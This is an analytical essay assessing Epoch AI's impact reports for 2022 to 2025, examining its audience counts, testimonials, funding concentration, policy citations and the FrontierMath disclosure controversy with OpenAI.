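# Epoch AI's annual impact reports and how it evaluates its own research

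## What Epoch AI is and what its four impact reports contain

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI) and forecasts how the technology will develop. It has published four impact reports, one for each year from 2022 to 2025. An impact report is an organisation's public account of what it produced, who took notice, what it spent and what it wants to do next. Governments, journalists and AI companies use Epoch's figures, and Epoch uses the reports to argue each year that this use does some good.

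### From volunteer project to independent nonprofit

Epoch began as a spare-time project. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), a TIME magazine profile, describes how Jaime Sevilla, then a PhD student at the University of Aberdeen, and his friend Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of academic papers, noting how much computing power and data each significant AI model had needed. Volunteers joined them in 2021. The group's paper on the results did well online in early 2022, and Sevilla sought philanthropic funding. In April 2022 the group became an organisation, with Sevilla as director.

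For nearly three years Epoch was not a charity in its own right. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also houses new projects, acted as its fiscal sponsor: an established charity that lends a project its legal status and receives donations on its behalf. In early 2025 Epoch left and became an independent 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. As Epoch AI (2026) noted in the report for 2025, this gave it a board of its own for the first time. The members were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. (Cotra and Davidson had each written a long forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, and explainers of those two forecasts are among the earliest things on Epoch's website.)

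Epoch keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. It builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for testing AI models. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of hard and mostly private mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch also runs other people's benchmarks on new models and publishes the scores. It writes forecasts on questions such as whether developers can keep increasing the computing power they use for training until 2030. It sells consulting and commissioned research to companies and governments, and puts any profit back into its public work. A client might get a short private report on its own strategic question while Epoch releases the underlying data to everybody.

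### The four reports

| Year covered | Published | Form | Main evidence | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | early February 2023 | long PDF with a very short web summary | research findings | $6.07 million over two years |
| 2023 | early 2024 | web page, about ten minutes' reading | list of outputs, prose account of who cited or consulted Epoch | no sum; one or two additional funders |
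| 2024 | around the turn of 2025 | web page, about 2,000 words | a page of counts, press mentions, general praise | up to $10 million over two years |
| 2025 | 16 January 2026 | web page, about 3,000 words | counts with growth multiples, answers to a user survey | $3 million, with room for $10 million more |

The 2022 report is the most like a research document. It contains Epoch's findings from that year, a description of its other activities, a section on impact, and a detailed budget. The accompanying web page, Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, is only a few paragraphs long. Epoch then had 13 people, many of them part-time.

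Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* puts its findings near the front and includes figures, such as the speed of AI chips per dollar doubling every 2.1 years. A table of the year's papers, reports and datasets follows. The case for impact is a narrative under four headings: media, conferences, mentions in industry and research, and policymakers. Almost all of it is specific examples, such as an article in The Economist or a consultation for a British ministry. Readers can check these examples but can't tell from them whether 2023 was a better year than 2022.

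Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* instead opens with three projects, each with a short note headed "Why this matters", and shortens the research findings to a sentence or two each. A later page called "2024 in numbers", the first of its kind, gives figures for outputs, data collected, website users, social media followers and money. Epoch also gave the percentage growth since 2023 for the audience figures.

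Epoch kept this layout in its report for 2025 and added to it. Most of the counts are now compared with the year before, usually as a multiple ("2.7× since 2024"). The report also includes ten testimonials from an impact survey in which Epoch asked its audience how the research had supported their work. The praise in earlier reports was mostly for Epoch's quality in general. A new section on governance and transparency points readers to a separate page on funders, clients and conflicts of interest.

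Epoch AI had not published an impact report for 2026 by the start of December that year. The newest items in *Our latest work*, its running list of publications, were short data notes, research reports and an account of a security incident. This is expected, because Epoch has always waited until a year was over or nearly over before reporting on it.

In April 2024, Epoch AI's *Articles*, an older version of that list, had the first two documents under the title "Impact Assessment". Epoch now calls them impact reports, which seems the better label because they record activity and reception and contain little assessment.

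### Whom the work is supposed to help

A theory of impact is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to change something in the world. Epoch's was fairly specific in 2022. It described itself as a group forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It planned to estimate when important capabilities were likely to arrive and study how people could influence progress. It expected its findings to be used by AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI from doing serious harm, and by the grantmakers who fund such research. This would then help the world govern the transition better. Epoch's largest donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), saw the work the same way, placing its 2023 grant to Epoch under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

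Epoch's intended audience widened over the next two reports. For 2024, it planned to develop relationships with the American, British and European governments to supply evidence for the regulation of AI. A year later, it described its mission as informing the public and hoped that its economic model of automation would become a standard tool for governments and academics, much as the DICE model has been in climate policy. Sevilla had already told Henshall that Epoch wanted to do for AI what William Nordhaus, the economist who built DICE, did for climate change.

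By June 2025 the theory had changed. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla argued that most information about AI will by default stay with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and other industries get a limited and delayed view. Epoch's job is to narrow that gap for everyone. Sevilla reasoned that if people collectively know more about AI, they will make better decisions on average, but added, "I will not agree with all the decisions that our work will inform". Epoch as an organisation takes no side on whether faster AI progress is good, and it makes no official policy recommendations, though it will point out what a policy would do. The people who have left Epoch illustrate the range of views within it. One co-founder started Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and another started Mechanize, a company that wants to help AI automate people's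 jobs. Epoch AI's *For press*, a page for journalists, now includes the phrase "nonadvocacy research nonprofit".

A good argument for the newer theory is that people on opposite sides of a dispute are more likely to accept a figure from somebody who has no stake in the outcome. But the change makes Epoch's impact harder to assess.

In 2022, one could in principle have checked Epoch's impact by asking the handful of grantmakers and safety researchers it had in mind whether they had used its work. That check isn't possible when the intended audience is "everyone", and it is difficult to think of an observation that would count against the claim that a better-informed society makes better decisions on average.

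The second is about what counts as success. If an Epoch forecast convinced an AI company that it could safely spend ten times as much on its next model, a donor who gave in 2023 to reduce the risks of advanced AI might well call that a harm. Under the 2025 theory, it would be a well-informed decision and so presumably a success. Epoch does not discuss this in its impact reports, which makes it hard to add up the uses they describe, because readers with different views of AI would disagree about whether the same use was a benefit or a harm.

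Part of the newer theory does concern specific people, though. Sevilla also wrote that Epoch prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially in government. Someone could ask those clients what they did with the advice.

### The reports as funding appeals

Each report discusses Epoch's funding at the end or, in one case, at the start. When Epoch published the first report in February 2023, it still had to raise money for a two-year budget. *Funders*, Epoch's public list of larger grants, shows $6.9 million from Open Philanthropy two months later. This grant probably explains why the next report doesn't request a specific sum. Epoch had covered its expenses until September 2025 and mainly wanted to depend less on one donor. The report's section on plans is still titled "Next year's goals and funding needs". The two most recent reports ask for donations both in the introduction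 and at the end.

Many charities combine impact reports with plans and funding requests. Rethink Priorities, for example, put its 2022 impact, its 2023 strategy and its funding gaps into a single post. The plain facts in such a document are probably sound, because donors can check something like a count of newsletter issues, and a false one would be embarrassing. But fundraising can skew the choice of what to include. An organisation asking for $10 million has more reason to lead with its most admired projects and quote its happiest users than to spend a page on a forecast that went wrong.

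In his June 2025 essay, Sevilla admitted that Epoch had been wrong to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only to contributing mathematicians who explicitly asked. He also conceded that OpenAI's access to the problems had lowered confidence in the benchmark results for OpenAI's models. Neither admission appears in the 2024 or 2025 impact report, although both reports feature FrontierMath prominently and name OpenAI as the sponsor or client. The 2025 numbers page does include an unflattering figure, a 30% fall in reports and papers, alongside the growth multiples.

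### From output to counterfactual impact

"Impact" can mean several different things, and much of the difficulty with these reports comes from switching between those meanings.

Regulators often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models a rule should cover. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both had training compute thresholds. Suppose Epoch estimates the training compute of several recent models and publishes the figures in its database, ten thousand people open the page, and an official cites the estimates in a government paper on AI. The published estimates are an *output*, and the ten thousand visitors are its *reach*. The citation counts as *use* because someone has done something with the estimates.

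Next, a ministry has to pick a threshold. It had planned to cover every model above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The estimates show that this would include dozens of small developers, so it chooses 10<sup>25</sup> instead. Here the research has led to a *changed decision*. But the ministry might equally have chosen 10<sup>25</sup> months earlier for its own reasons and cited Epoch afterwards to make its paper look well researched. The published paper would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require an earlier draft or an honest account from an official.

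*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. It can be close to zero even when the decision depended on Epoch's figures. If the ministry's own analysts would have produced similar estimates in time, the threshold would have been 10<sup>25</sup> anyway. If they would have needed another year, Epoch's contribution is getting the better rule a year earlier. Epoch gets credit for the whole difference only if nobody else would have done the work.

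Whether the estimates were correct is separate from how much impact they had. A figure that is wrong by a factor of ten can still attract readers, appear in government papers and lead to a rule change, in which case its counterfactual impact is large and bad.

The evidence gets scarcer with each step. A publisher can count its own outputs, read its site statistics and, with some searching, find citations. Showing that a decision changed requires testimony from the person who made it, and showing counterfactual impact also requires knowing what substitutes there were. Henshall's profile has a little evidence of this last kind. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, called Epoch's database an invaluable resource for policymakers working on compute thresholds, and thought that no other database in the world was as exhaustive and rigorous. If he was right, a substitute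 would have been hard to find. However, Heim belonged to Epoch's founding group and was still affiliated with it, and Henshall quotes no official on what the thresholds would otherwise have been.

Epoch has sometimes claimed more influence than its evidence shows. At the top of its report for 2023, it announced "a direct impact on government policies". As support, it listed consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and for the European Commission's research centre, a paper by the British department that discussed Epoch's work, and a submission to a House of Lords inquiry. These show that officials asked for the work and, in one case, wrote about it, but Epoch identified no policy that changed as a result. In its report for 2024, Epoch stated that its study of the limits to AI scaling was "already helping governments plan" infrastructure. The only government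 body it named in connection with the study was the US Congressional Budget Office, which had discussed the study in a report.

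## Counts of output, audience and mentions

Epoch's two latest reports each have a page of figures on how much it published, how many people saw the work and how often others mentioned it. For 2023, Epoch gave only a count of research outputs, but most of that year's audience figures can be calculated from the growth rates it published a year later. The table marks such derived figures with "≈". The 2025 figures and the changes in the fifth column are from Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). As a check, the last column divides the 2025 figure by the one Epoch had published for 2024.

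| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2025, as Epoch stated it | Change from the published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, papers and other major outputs | 19 | 20 | 14 | −30% | −30% |
| Data Insights (short notes on one graph) | – | 14 | 38 | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Newsletter issues | – | ≈4 | 40 | 10× | – |
| Notable mentions in media and reports | – | 200+ | 107 | 2× | about 0.5× |
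| Active website users | ≈63,000 | 229,000 | 987,000 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| Domains linking to the site | ≈340 | 1,700 | 6,700 | 4× | 3.9× |
| Newsletter subscribers | ≈690 | 3,500+ | 10,300 | 2.8× | 2.9× |
| LinkedIn followers | ≈260 | 3,500+ | 7,500 | 2× | 2.1× |
| Twitter followers | ≈2,800 | 16,000+ | 31,000 | 2× | 1.9× |

Epoch's website had roughly fifteen times as many users in 2025 as in 2023. Its Twitter following grew nearly sixfold in 2024 but then only doubled. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway, because public interest in AI was rising quickly over the same period. Epoch gives no baseline, such as the growth of similar organisations, for estimating how much.

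### Series that stop

Academic citations are the most obvious gap. In its report for 2022, Epoch reported about 20 citations for one paper. The next year it claimed "hundreds of citations" across academic and industry publications but gave no total. The two later pages of figures have no citation count. This is a bit odd, as outsiders can easily look up citations, and Epoch's have presumably increased. Perhaps Epoch lost interest in them when its intended audience became the general public.

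The numbers page for 2025 also leaves out how much data Epoch collected, although Epoch calls data "the backbone of our work" in the same report. In 2024 it added more than 1,200 AI models to its databases, along with 170 estimates of training compute, 75 AI chips and other accelerators, and 130 benchmark evaluations. These were some of the more informative figures. Adding a model's name and date to a database is quick, but estimating its training compute can take a lot of research, and the 2024 figures showed about one new estimate for every seven new models. A donor might well want to know whether that ratio got better or worse in 2025.

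### Two hundred mentions or fifty-four

Most of the multiples agree with the earlier figures, allowing for rounding, but the one for notable mentions does not. Epoch reported "200+" notable mentions for 2024. A year later it reported 107 and described this as twice the 2024 figure, which implies about 54 in 2024. Even if "2×" was rounded from anything between 1.5 and 2.5, the 2024 figure would be between 43 and 71.

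Epoch doesn't explain this in either report. The most likely explanation is that it adopted a stricter definition of "notable" and recounted 2024 using it. Epoch has never published a definition, so it was free to change it. A recount would make both the 107 and the doubling correct, and would mean that the earlier report used a much looser standard.

The 200 seems unlikely to have been a running total since Epoch began. If only 54 of those mentions came in 2024, nearly 150 would have come in the previous two years, when Epoch was far less well known.

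Or somebody may have made a mistake. There is a small precedent on the 2024 page, where Epoch reported ten new hires, "+77% from 2023". Taken literally, this means that it hired 5.65 people in 2023. But ten is 77% of 13, so the percentage probably describes growth in total staff from 13 to 23 and ended up under the wrong label. The error is minor, but it shows that the page was not checked very carefully.

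Finally, both counts could be correct and use the same standard, with an error only in the multiple. Mentions would then have fallen by almost half in a year when the number of sites linking to Epoch quadrupled, which is hard to believe, but nothing in the reports rules it out.

A reader can't tell whether Epoch's notable mentions rose or fell in 2025. This matters more than an ordinary slip because mentions are the only figure on the page that measures use of the research rather than views of it. Epoch names four of the 107 mentions, and could settle the question by publishing the full list for each year.

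### More pieces, fewer papers

Epoch introduced its 2025 report by saying it had published over a hundred outputs. The categories on the numbers page add up to 115. Counted the same way, the 2024 total was about 42, so output nearly tripled.

Newsletter issues and Data Insights account for 78 of the 115 outputs. Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, started at the end of 2024, and its issue count rose tenfold from four mostly because it ran for a whole year. Reports and papers fell from 20 to 14. They can take much more work than a newsletter issue, which comes out nearly every week. Epoch AI allowed about three months for each of the focused reports it would write if it found a funder. A total that counts papers and newsletter issues equally will rise whenever an organisation moves staff from papers to newsletters.

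The 30% fall may partly reflect a change in what Epoch AI counted. The 2024 figure was for "major releases", and that year's highlights included a benchmark and a collection of databases. In 2025, Epoch counted "reports & papers" and listed new databases separately. The 2023 figure was broader still. Epoch announced "almost 20 reports" for that year, but its table of outputs also includes a dashboard, a dataset, an interactive model and two opinion pieces, and only 13 of the items are labelled reports or papers. By that narrower count, Epoch wrote about as many reports and papers in 2025 as in 2023, with a larger staff.

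Epoch says it writes shorter pieces because its readers are busy and AI changes quickly. A short piece can be worth more than a long one. For example, one of its most-read newsletter issues of 2025 estimated that a typical ChatGPT query uses less energy than a light bulb does in five minutes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later corroborated the estimate, and that Google reported similar energy use per prompt for its Gemini model.

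Page views are a poor guide to how closely people read these pieces. Epoch AI reports that the two short formats drew nearly half a million website views and nearly 5,000 hours of attention, or about 36 seconds per view. That is enough time to take in a graph but not to follow an argument. The average presumably combines many people who left at once with some who read to the end, and it excludes anyone who read the newsletter by email.

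Measures like these become worse guides to what they are supposed to measure once people have a reason to push them up, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Epoch shows these numbers to donors, and frequent, short, easily shared work would raise nearly all of them. But nothing suggests that Epoch chose its formats to improve its totals, and it published the fall in papers itself.

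### Who mentioned Epoch

In 2022 the main policy example was a group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Epoch named more in each later report:

| Year | Government and policy | Media | Companies, books and essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK science department; European Commission's Joint Research Centre; House of Lords inquiry | TIME, The Economist, MIT Technology Review, New York Times | Google's announcement of its Bard chatbot; NVIDIA's blog; *The Little Book of Deep Learning* |
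| 2024 | US Congressional Budget Office; US export control agency | Science, Ars Technica, TIME | Satya Nadella of Microsoft; Sundar Pichai of Google; the essay *Situational Awareness* |
| 2025 | Federal Reserve staff note; International Energy Agency | Financial Times | the scenario *AI 2027* |

Some of these entries are more useful as evidence than others. Epoch made its submission to the House of Lords on its own initiative or by invitation, and a submission doesn't show that anybody used it. Nadella and Pichai run companies that sell AI, so they have a reason to like a chart of rapid growth. The policy documents are more useful, because readers can look up how each one uses Epoch's work.

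### What the policy documents took from it

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, relies on Epoch the most. Its chapter on future capabilities argues that more computing power, more data and better algorithms have improved AI quickly, and that this will probably continue for several years. It cites Epoch's research on all three: training compute grew by a factor of 55 million in a decade, training data grows by over 50% a year, and better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed each year. Three of the chapter's charts also come from Epoch or its staff.

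The officials could still have made the argument without Epoch, because they also cited OpenAI's older analysis of compute and the original research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. But their numbers would have been older and patchier. They also cited an Epoch analysis of language models that was still unpublished, which suggests that they were in touch with the researchers and weren't citing Epoch just for show.

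No decision can be traced to these figures. The UK government stated that the paper was not a policy position, and the paper's main conclusion was that AI risk needs more research. Much of the paper covers risks such as bias and misinformation, to which Epoch's trends have little relevance.

The Federal Reserve document, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), compares countries on infrastructure, energy, investment and business use of AI. One chart uses Epoch's data on large clusters of AI chips, from which Haag concluded that the United States controls an estimated 74% of the world's high-end AI compute, China 14% and the EU 4.8%.

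According to a note under the chart, the data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The main text doesn't mention this, though it makes a large difference. If the coverage is 15%, the American clusters in the data are about 11% of the world total, and the true American share could in principle be anything from 11% to 96%, depending on who owns the rest. The true share is probably much nearer to the 74% in the data than to either extreme, but only if the missing clusters are spread across countries roughly like the observed ones. Haag gives a reason to doubt that they are in an appendix, writing that China hides much of its computing capacity and that smuggled chips may lead outsiders to underestimate it.

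Haag's overall conclusion would hold without Epoch's data, because the United States also has far more data centres than any other country in the comparison and added 5.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2024, against 1.6 in the EU. But the comparison would lose its only measure specific to AI. The obvious substitute is the Top500 list of supercomputers, but Haag warns against relying on it because China stopped reporting its machines around 2023. This is modest evidence that Epoch's data filled a gap.

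The note recommends no policy, and articles in this series give the views of individual staff members. Epoch lists the note under the label "Federal Reserve", which makes it sound more official than it is.

There is less evidence about the other documents. Epoch reported that the Congressional Budget Office had discussed Epoch's study of the limits to scaling. The office's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* outlines how AI could affect growth, jobs and the federal budget, and describes the direction and size of those effects as uncertain. The House Budget Committee (2024), which commissioned it, called the analysis qualitative. Such a report may well influence how members of Congress think about AI, but it isn't a plan for power stations or data centres.

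The International Energy Agency (IEA) published *Energy and AI* in April 2025. The summary of one chapter, *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, includes a chart of training compute for "notable" AI models. Epoch uses the same term to name one of its databases, so this may be where the agency used Epoch's data. The chart is background to the chapter's main concern, the electricity that data centres consume, which was about 1.5% of the world total in 2024.

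In its 2024 report, Epoch AI said that the "US Industry and Security Bureau" had cited its data, apparently meaning the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export controls on AI chips. This mention might matter most, because a citation in one of the bureau's rules would be closer to a binding decision than anything else in the table. It is also the hardest to follow up, because Epoch didn't name the document that contained the citation.

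The citations may still indicate some influence. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how governments use research, argued in the 1970s that research seldom settles a particular decision and more often slowly changes what officials take for granted. If British officials now think of AI progress in terms of compute, data and algorithms, with a growth rate for each, Epoch may have had a good deal of influence that no single document would show, though this kind of influence is also very easy to claim.

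### The case for counting anyway

A small organisation can collect all of the figures above in a day or two. A proper study of whether its work changed a decision would require interviewing officials, who may not remember or may not be free to say.

Outsiders can also check some of these counts, such as Epoch's followers and newsletter issues. Just before Christmas 2025, Epoch AI put its output for the year at 36 Data Insights and 37 newsletter issues. The final figures three weeks later were 38 and 40, about the increase one would expect. Outsiders can't check the number of website users, because only Epoch can see its traffic.

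Counts suit Epoch better than they would suit most research groups, because Epoch wants to be a source that everyone shares, and being widely read and cited is a large part of that goal. An organisation trying to persuade one ministry to change one rule would learn little from having a million visitors. The range of people who cite Epoch is probably better evidence than the number. A Federal Reserve economist, British officials and *AI 2027* have little in common, but all took figures from Epoch.

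## What users, funders and clients say

A citation shows that someone took a figure from Epoch, but rarely what they did with it. Users can say more about this, and Epoch's report for 2025 includes ten testimonials, each with the respondent's name and employer.

### A survey of satisfied readers

Epoch AI surveyed people it called "key stakeholders who benefit from our work" and asked how its research had supported them over the past year. It also advertised the survey at the end of its December 2025 list of popular pieces, inviting anyone who had found its outputs helpful to take part. It published ten answers, which it introduced as "some of" the responses. Epoch AI did not say how many people it invited, how many replied, how it chose the ten or whether anyone complained.

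Satisfied readers were more likely to respond, and Epoch asked for good news and chose which answers to show. The page could look the same whether 300 people replied and most were indifferent or 12 replied and all were delighted. The answers can show that a particular use happened at least once, especially where a respondent names a document that outsiders can look up, but not what share of Epoch's audience finds the work useful.

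About half of the answers name no particular use. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, both policy research groups, said they cite Epoch more than almost anyone else. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford uses Epoch's materials in talks. Caleb Withers, at a Washington think tank, credited Epoch with helping to accurately describe trends such as reasoning models. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reported that people in federal policy circles say all camps trust Epoch. This is hearsay, but it is the only answer that bears on whether Epoch's neutrality makes its figures easier to accept.

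The other five are more specific:

| Respondent | What they used | Purpose | Tie on Epoch's public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving | estimates from Epoch's reports | an analysis of when advanced AI will arrive, to guide grants | largest donor |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | a parameter in a forecasting model | none |
| Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind | the "Rosetta Stone" method | measuring unreleased models | client |
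| Philip Fox, KIRA Center | database of AI chip clusters | a report on German computing capacity | none |
| Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research | Epoch's statistics | flashcards for memorising them | none |

None of the ten respondents works for a government, and none describes a decision that would have gone differently without Epoch.

### From a chip database to a German cabinet paper

Fox's answer is the easiest to check. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer argued that Germany has too little computing capacity for AI and should build more. Schnitzer chairs the council of economists that advises the German government, so the government was likely to consider the report.

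It relies heavily on Epoch, as Fox said. Its claim that Germany has less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity comes from Epoch's database, as does most of its comparison of countries' expansion plans, which puts Germany in the third of four groups. These data cover only 10–20% of world capacity. Fox and colleagues gave that figure under their chart but still called the picture representative, which the coverage alone can't establish.

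They then set out three strategies for the end of 2028, measured by the electrical power of the computing equipment. The two smaller ones assume that German demand grows 27% a year, from 1.6 gigawatts in 2025 to 4.2, based on estimates by the consultancies Deloitte and McKinsey. Domestic data centres would cover 20% of that demand (0.8 gigawatts) in one strategy and 80% (3.4 gigawatts) in the other.

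The third strategy adds training Germany's own frontier models, and Epoch's data do matter here. Training compute for such models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Fox and colleagues assumed growth of 3.5 to 4 times a year from now on, which implies a training run of 1.5 to 2.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations at the end of 2028. That would take the equivalent of 1.7 to 2.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Adding chips to run the finished models brings the range to 2.5 to 9.5 million. The midpoint of 6 million would need about 5.9 gigawatts.

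KIRA filed a version of the report in the German parliament's lobby register. *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), the federal government's strategy for data centres, cites KIRA's range of 0.8 to 5.9 gigawatts and its demand estimate of 4.2 gigawatts. A calculation based partly on Epoch's data reached a cabinet document in under six months.

It doesn't seem to have changed the government's target, though. The strategy aims to at least quadruple the capacity of AI data centres by 2030. Borderstep, a German research institute, had put existing capacity at about 0.5 gigawatts and forecast about 2 gigawatts by 2030, also a fourfold increase. The government called Borderstep's estimate of current capacity the most reliable available, and used KIRA's range alongside other forecasts to show that much more capacity was needed. The target would very probably have been the same without KIRA, and Epoch's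 connection to it is even less direct.

### The capabilities index in other people's work

Developers keep replacing benchmarks as models master them, so an old model and a new one often have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and the further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected result. The method can compare models A and C if A shares one benchmark with B, and B shares another with C. The ECI applies this method to more than three dozen benchmarks.

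Lifland said that the AI Futures Project had used the ECI to estimate the recent rate of software progress, for a model it was about to release. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced that model, relies mainly on a different measure, the evaluation group METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It also describes many of the model's parameter values as intuitive guesses. The project's median date for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than in its previous model, and the project attributed the change more to better modelling than to new data. The ECI was probably a useful input with a modest effect on the headline forecast.

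Epoch's revenue data appear more openly in the announcement. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this extrapolation some weight as a rough check. (The same group wrote *AI 2027*, one of the four mentions that Epoch chose to name in its 2025 report, so the mention and the testimonial are not two separate signs of a wide audience.)

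Shah's claim is harder to check because it concerns models that only Google DeepMind can see. Shah said the Rosetta Stone method helps the company understand these models and "supports a wide variety of decision-making", but was not yet sure whether the company would use it to forecast dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind commissioned the Rosetta Stone paper, and its researchers helped write it. Since the company wanted such a method enough to pay for one, it might well have developed it anyway.

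The use of the index by a rival, Anthropic, is better documented. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public account of the tests done before release, Anthropic described its own version of the ECI. The company combined its internal benchmark results with public ones for about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's dataset. It then compared the recent pace of improvement in its models with the earlier pace. It found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it divided the two periods.

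This mattered because one of Anthropic's risk thresholds concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The index led Anthropic to examine whether the model had crossed that threshold, and Anthropic used other evidence to conclude that it had not. Staff interviews indicated that the gains came from human research, and in reaching its decision the company relied most on its own daily experience of using the model. Anthropic could have built something similar from its internal tests alone, but the comparison would have left out most of the models. Epoch publicly lists only one small job for Anthropic, a benchmark pilot in 2024, and Anthropic described its use of the index without being prompted by a survey.

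### Donors and customers among the witnesses

Muehlhauser and Shah work for organisations that have paid Epoch, and Bommasani spoke partly for colleagues at the Stanford AI Index, another client. Epoch disclosed its work for Google DeepMind and the AI Index elsewhere in the 2025 report. It did not mention in the report that Coefficient Giving is its largest donor, but it pointed readers to its list of funders.

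Some of these ties go back years. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch programmed Tom Davidson's forecasting model and ran the simulations for it. Davidson was then at Open Philanthropy and later joined Epoch's board. GovAI and Redwood Research have no listed tie to Epoch, but Coefficient Giving has funded both too.

The statements may still be true, and Muehlhauser is in a good position to know which figures went into Coefficient Giving's analysis. But funders have a reason to think that the research they paid for was worth the money, and testimony from such a closely connected group is weak evidence of what readers outside it think.

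By value, about 96% of the donations Epoch AI lists with a stated amount come from Coefficient Giving. It lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling $47.8 million. The latest, for $22.7 million, is nearly as large as the previous eight combined and more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

In its report for 2023, Epoch hoped to find additional funders. It has since found several, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. But since the start of 2024, Coefficient Giving has given $38.8 million, while the listed gifts from all other donors total about $2.1 million, so Epoch still depends on one donor almost as much as before. Client fees reduce this dependence somewhat, though Epoch doesn't publish the amounts.

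### What a renewed grant shows

Coefficient Giving has watched Epoch for more than four years and has given it more money when it could have stopped, which is decent evidence that it values the work. Muehlhauser's answer shows that the foundation also uses Epoch's work, so its renewals partly reflect its own needs. They are better evidence of Epoch's usefulness to one foundation than to society at large.

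Epoch lists the purpose of most of the money only as "General Support". A foundation might give a larger grant because Epoch's past work changed important decisions, because the foundation has more to spend on AI, or because it likes Epoch's plans for the next few years.

One small donor explained their reasoning publicly on Manifund, a platform where selected people ("regrantors") direct money to projects. The regrantor called Epoch's work far better than any competitor's and gave what they described as a token amount. They had not checked most of the work carefully, but had noticed one apparent error in how Epoch counted the parameters of a model that uses only some of them at a time. Epoch later published an argument for its choice that persuaded them. They were less sure that Epoch's work reached the right people, because they were "totally in a massive bubble" and had seen only scattered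 examples, such as Epoch's graphs in a Microsoft presentation. So even a well-informed supporter relied mostly on the quality of the research and on the kinds of mention that Epoch already counts.

Government clients might provide better evidence of whether Epoch AI's work is useful. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and the British science department has hired it repeatedly, so the department presumably got something it needed. The EU's AI Office is also a client. Neither appears among the ten testimonials, perhaps because officials can't easily endorse a supplier or discuss unfinished policy.

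### Who paid for FrontierMath

The most serious dispute over Epoch's independence concerns FrontierMath. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's role, which became public the following month. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

A mathematician who objected to working for OpenAI had no chance to refuse. Readers of the results also needed to know that OpenAI could see the test problems, and they didn't. A company with that access might train on the problems or pick the version of its model that does best on them, and outsiders have to take its word if it says it did neither.

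When Sevilla made his admission in June 2025, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer every AI company access on equal terms, either by publishing the problems or by charging a fee. It also promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to name the funders whenever it released a benchmark. OpenAI remained the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, including the harder Tier 4 then in preparation. But Epoch held back 20 of the 50 Tier 4 problems so that it could test models on questions OpenAI had not seen.

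A newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses problems that nobody had solved, which avoids part of the difficulty because there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI names Schmidt Sciences as the funder of the pilot and OpenAI as a client for work on the verifier, the program that checks solutions. Epoch seems to have kept its promise of disclosure here while continuing to work for OpenAI.

Epoch's other safeguards are useful but incomplete. It publishes its clients' names but not how much they paid, and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. It says full editorial independence is one of the things it looks for when choosing partners. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch therefore profits if the boom it studies continues, and it doesn't say how large the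 holdings are.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many supposedly independent evaluators are too closely tied to AI companies and their investors. The essay discusses METR and two other groups rather than Epoch, but it borrows a useful test from METR, which asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading all the conflicts of interest behind it. Sevilla has in effect answered yes for OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, though the answer is probably no for a count of chips in German data centres.

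Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch concluded that the obstacles to further scaling could probably be overcome. That conclusion suits a company investing heavily in scaling, but Epoch had reached much the same view in its own study a year earlier.

### Use that might do harm

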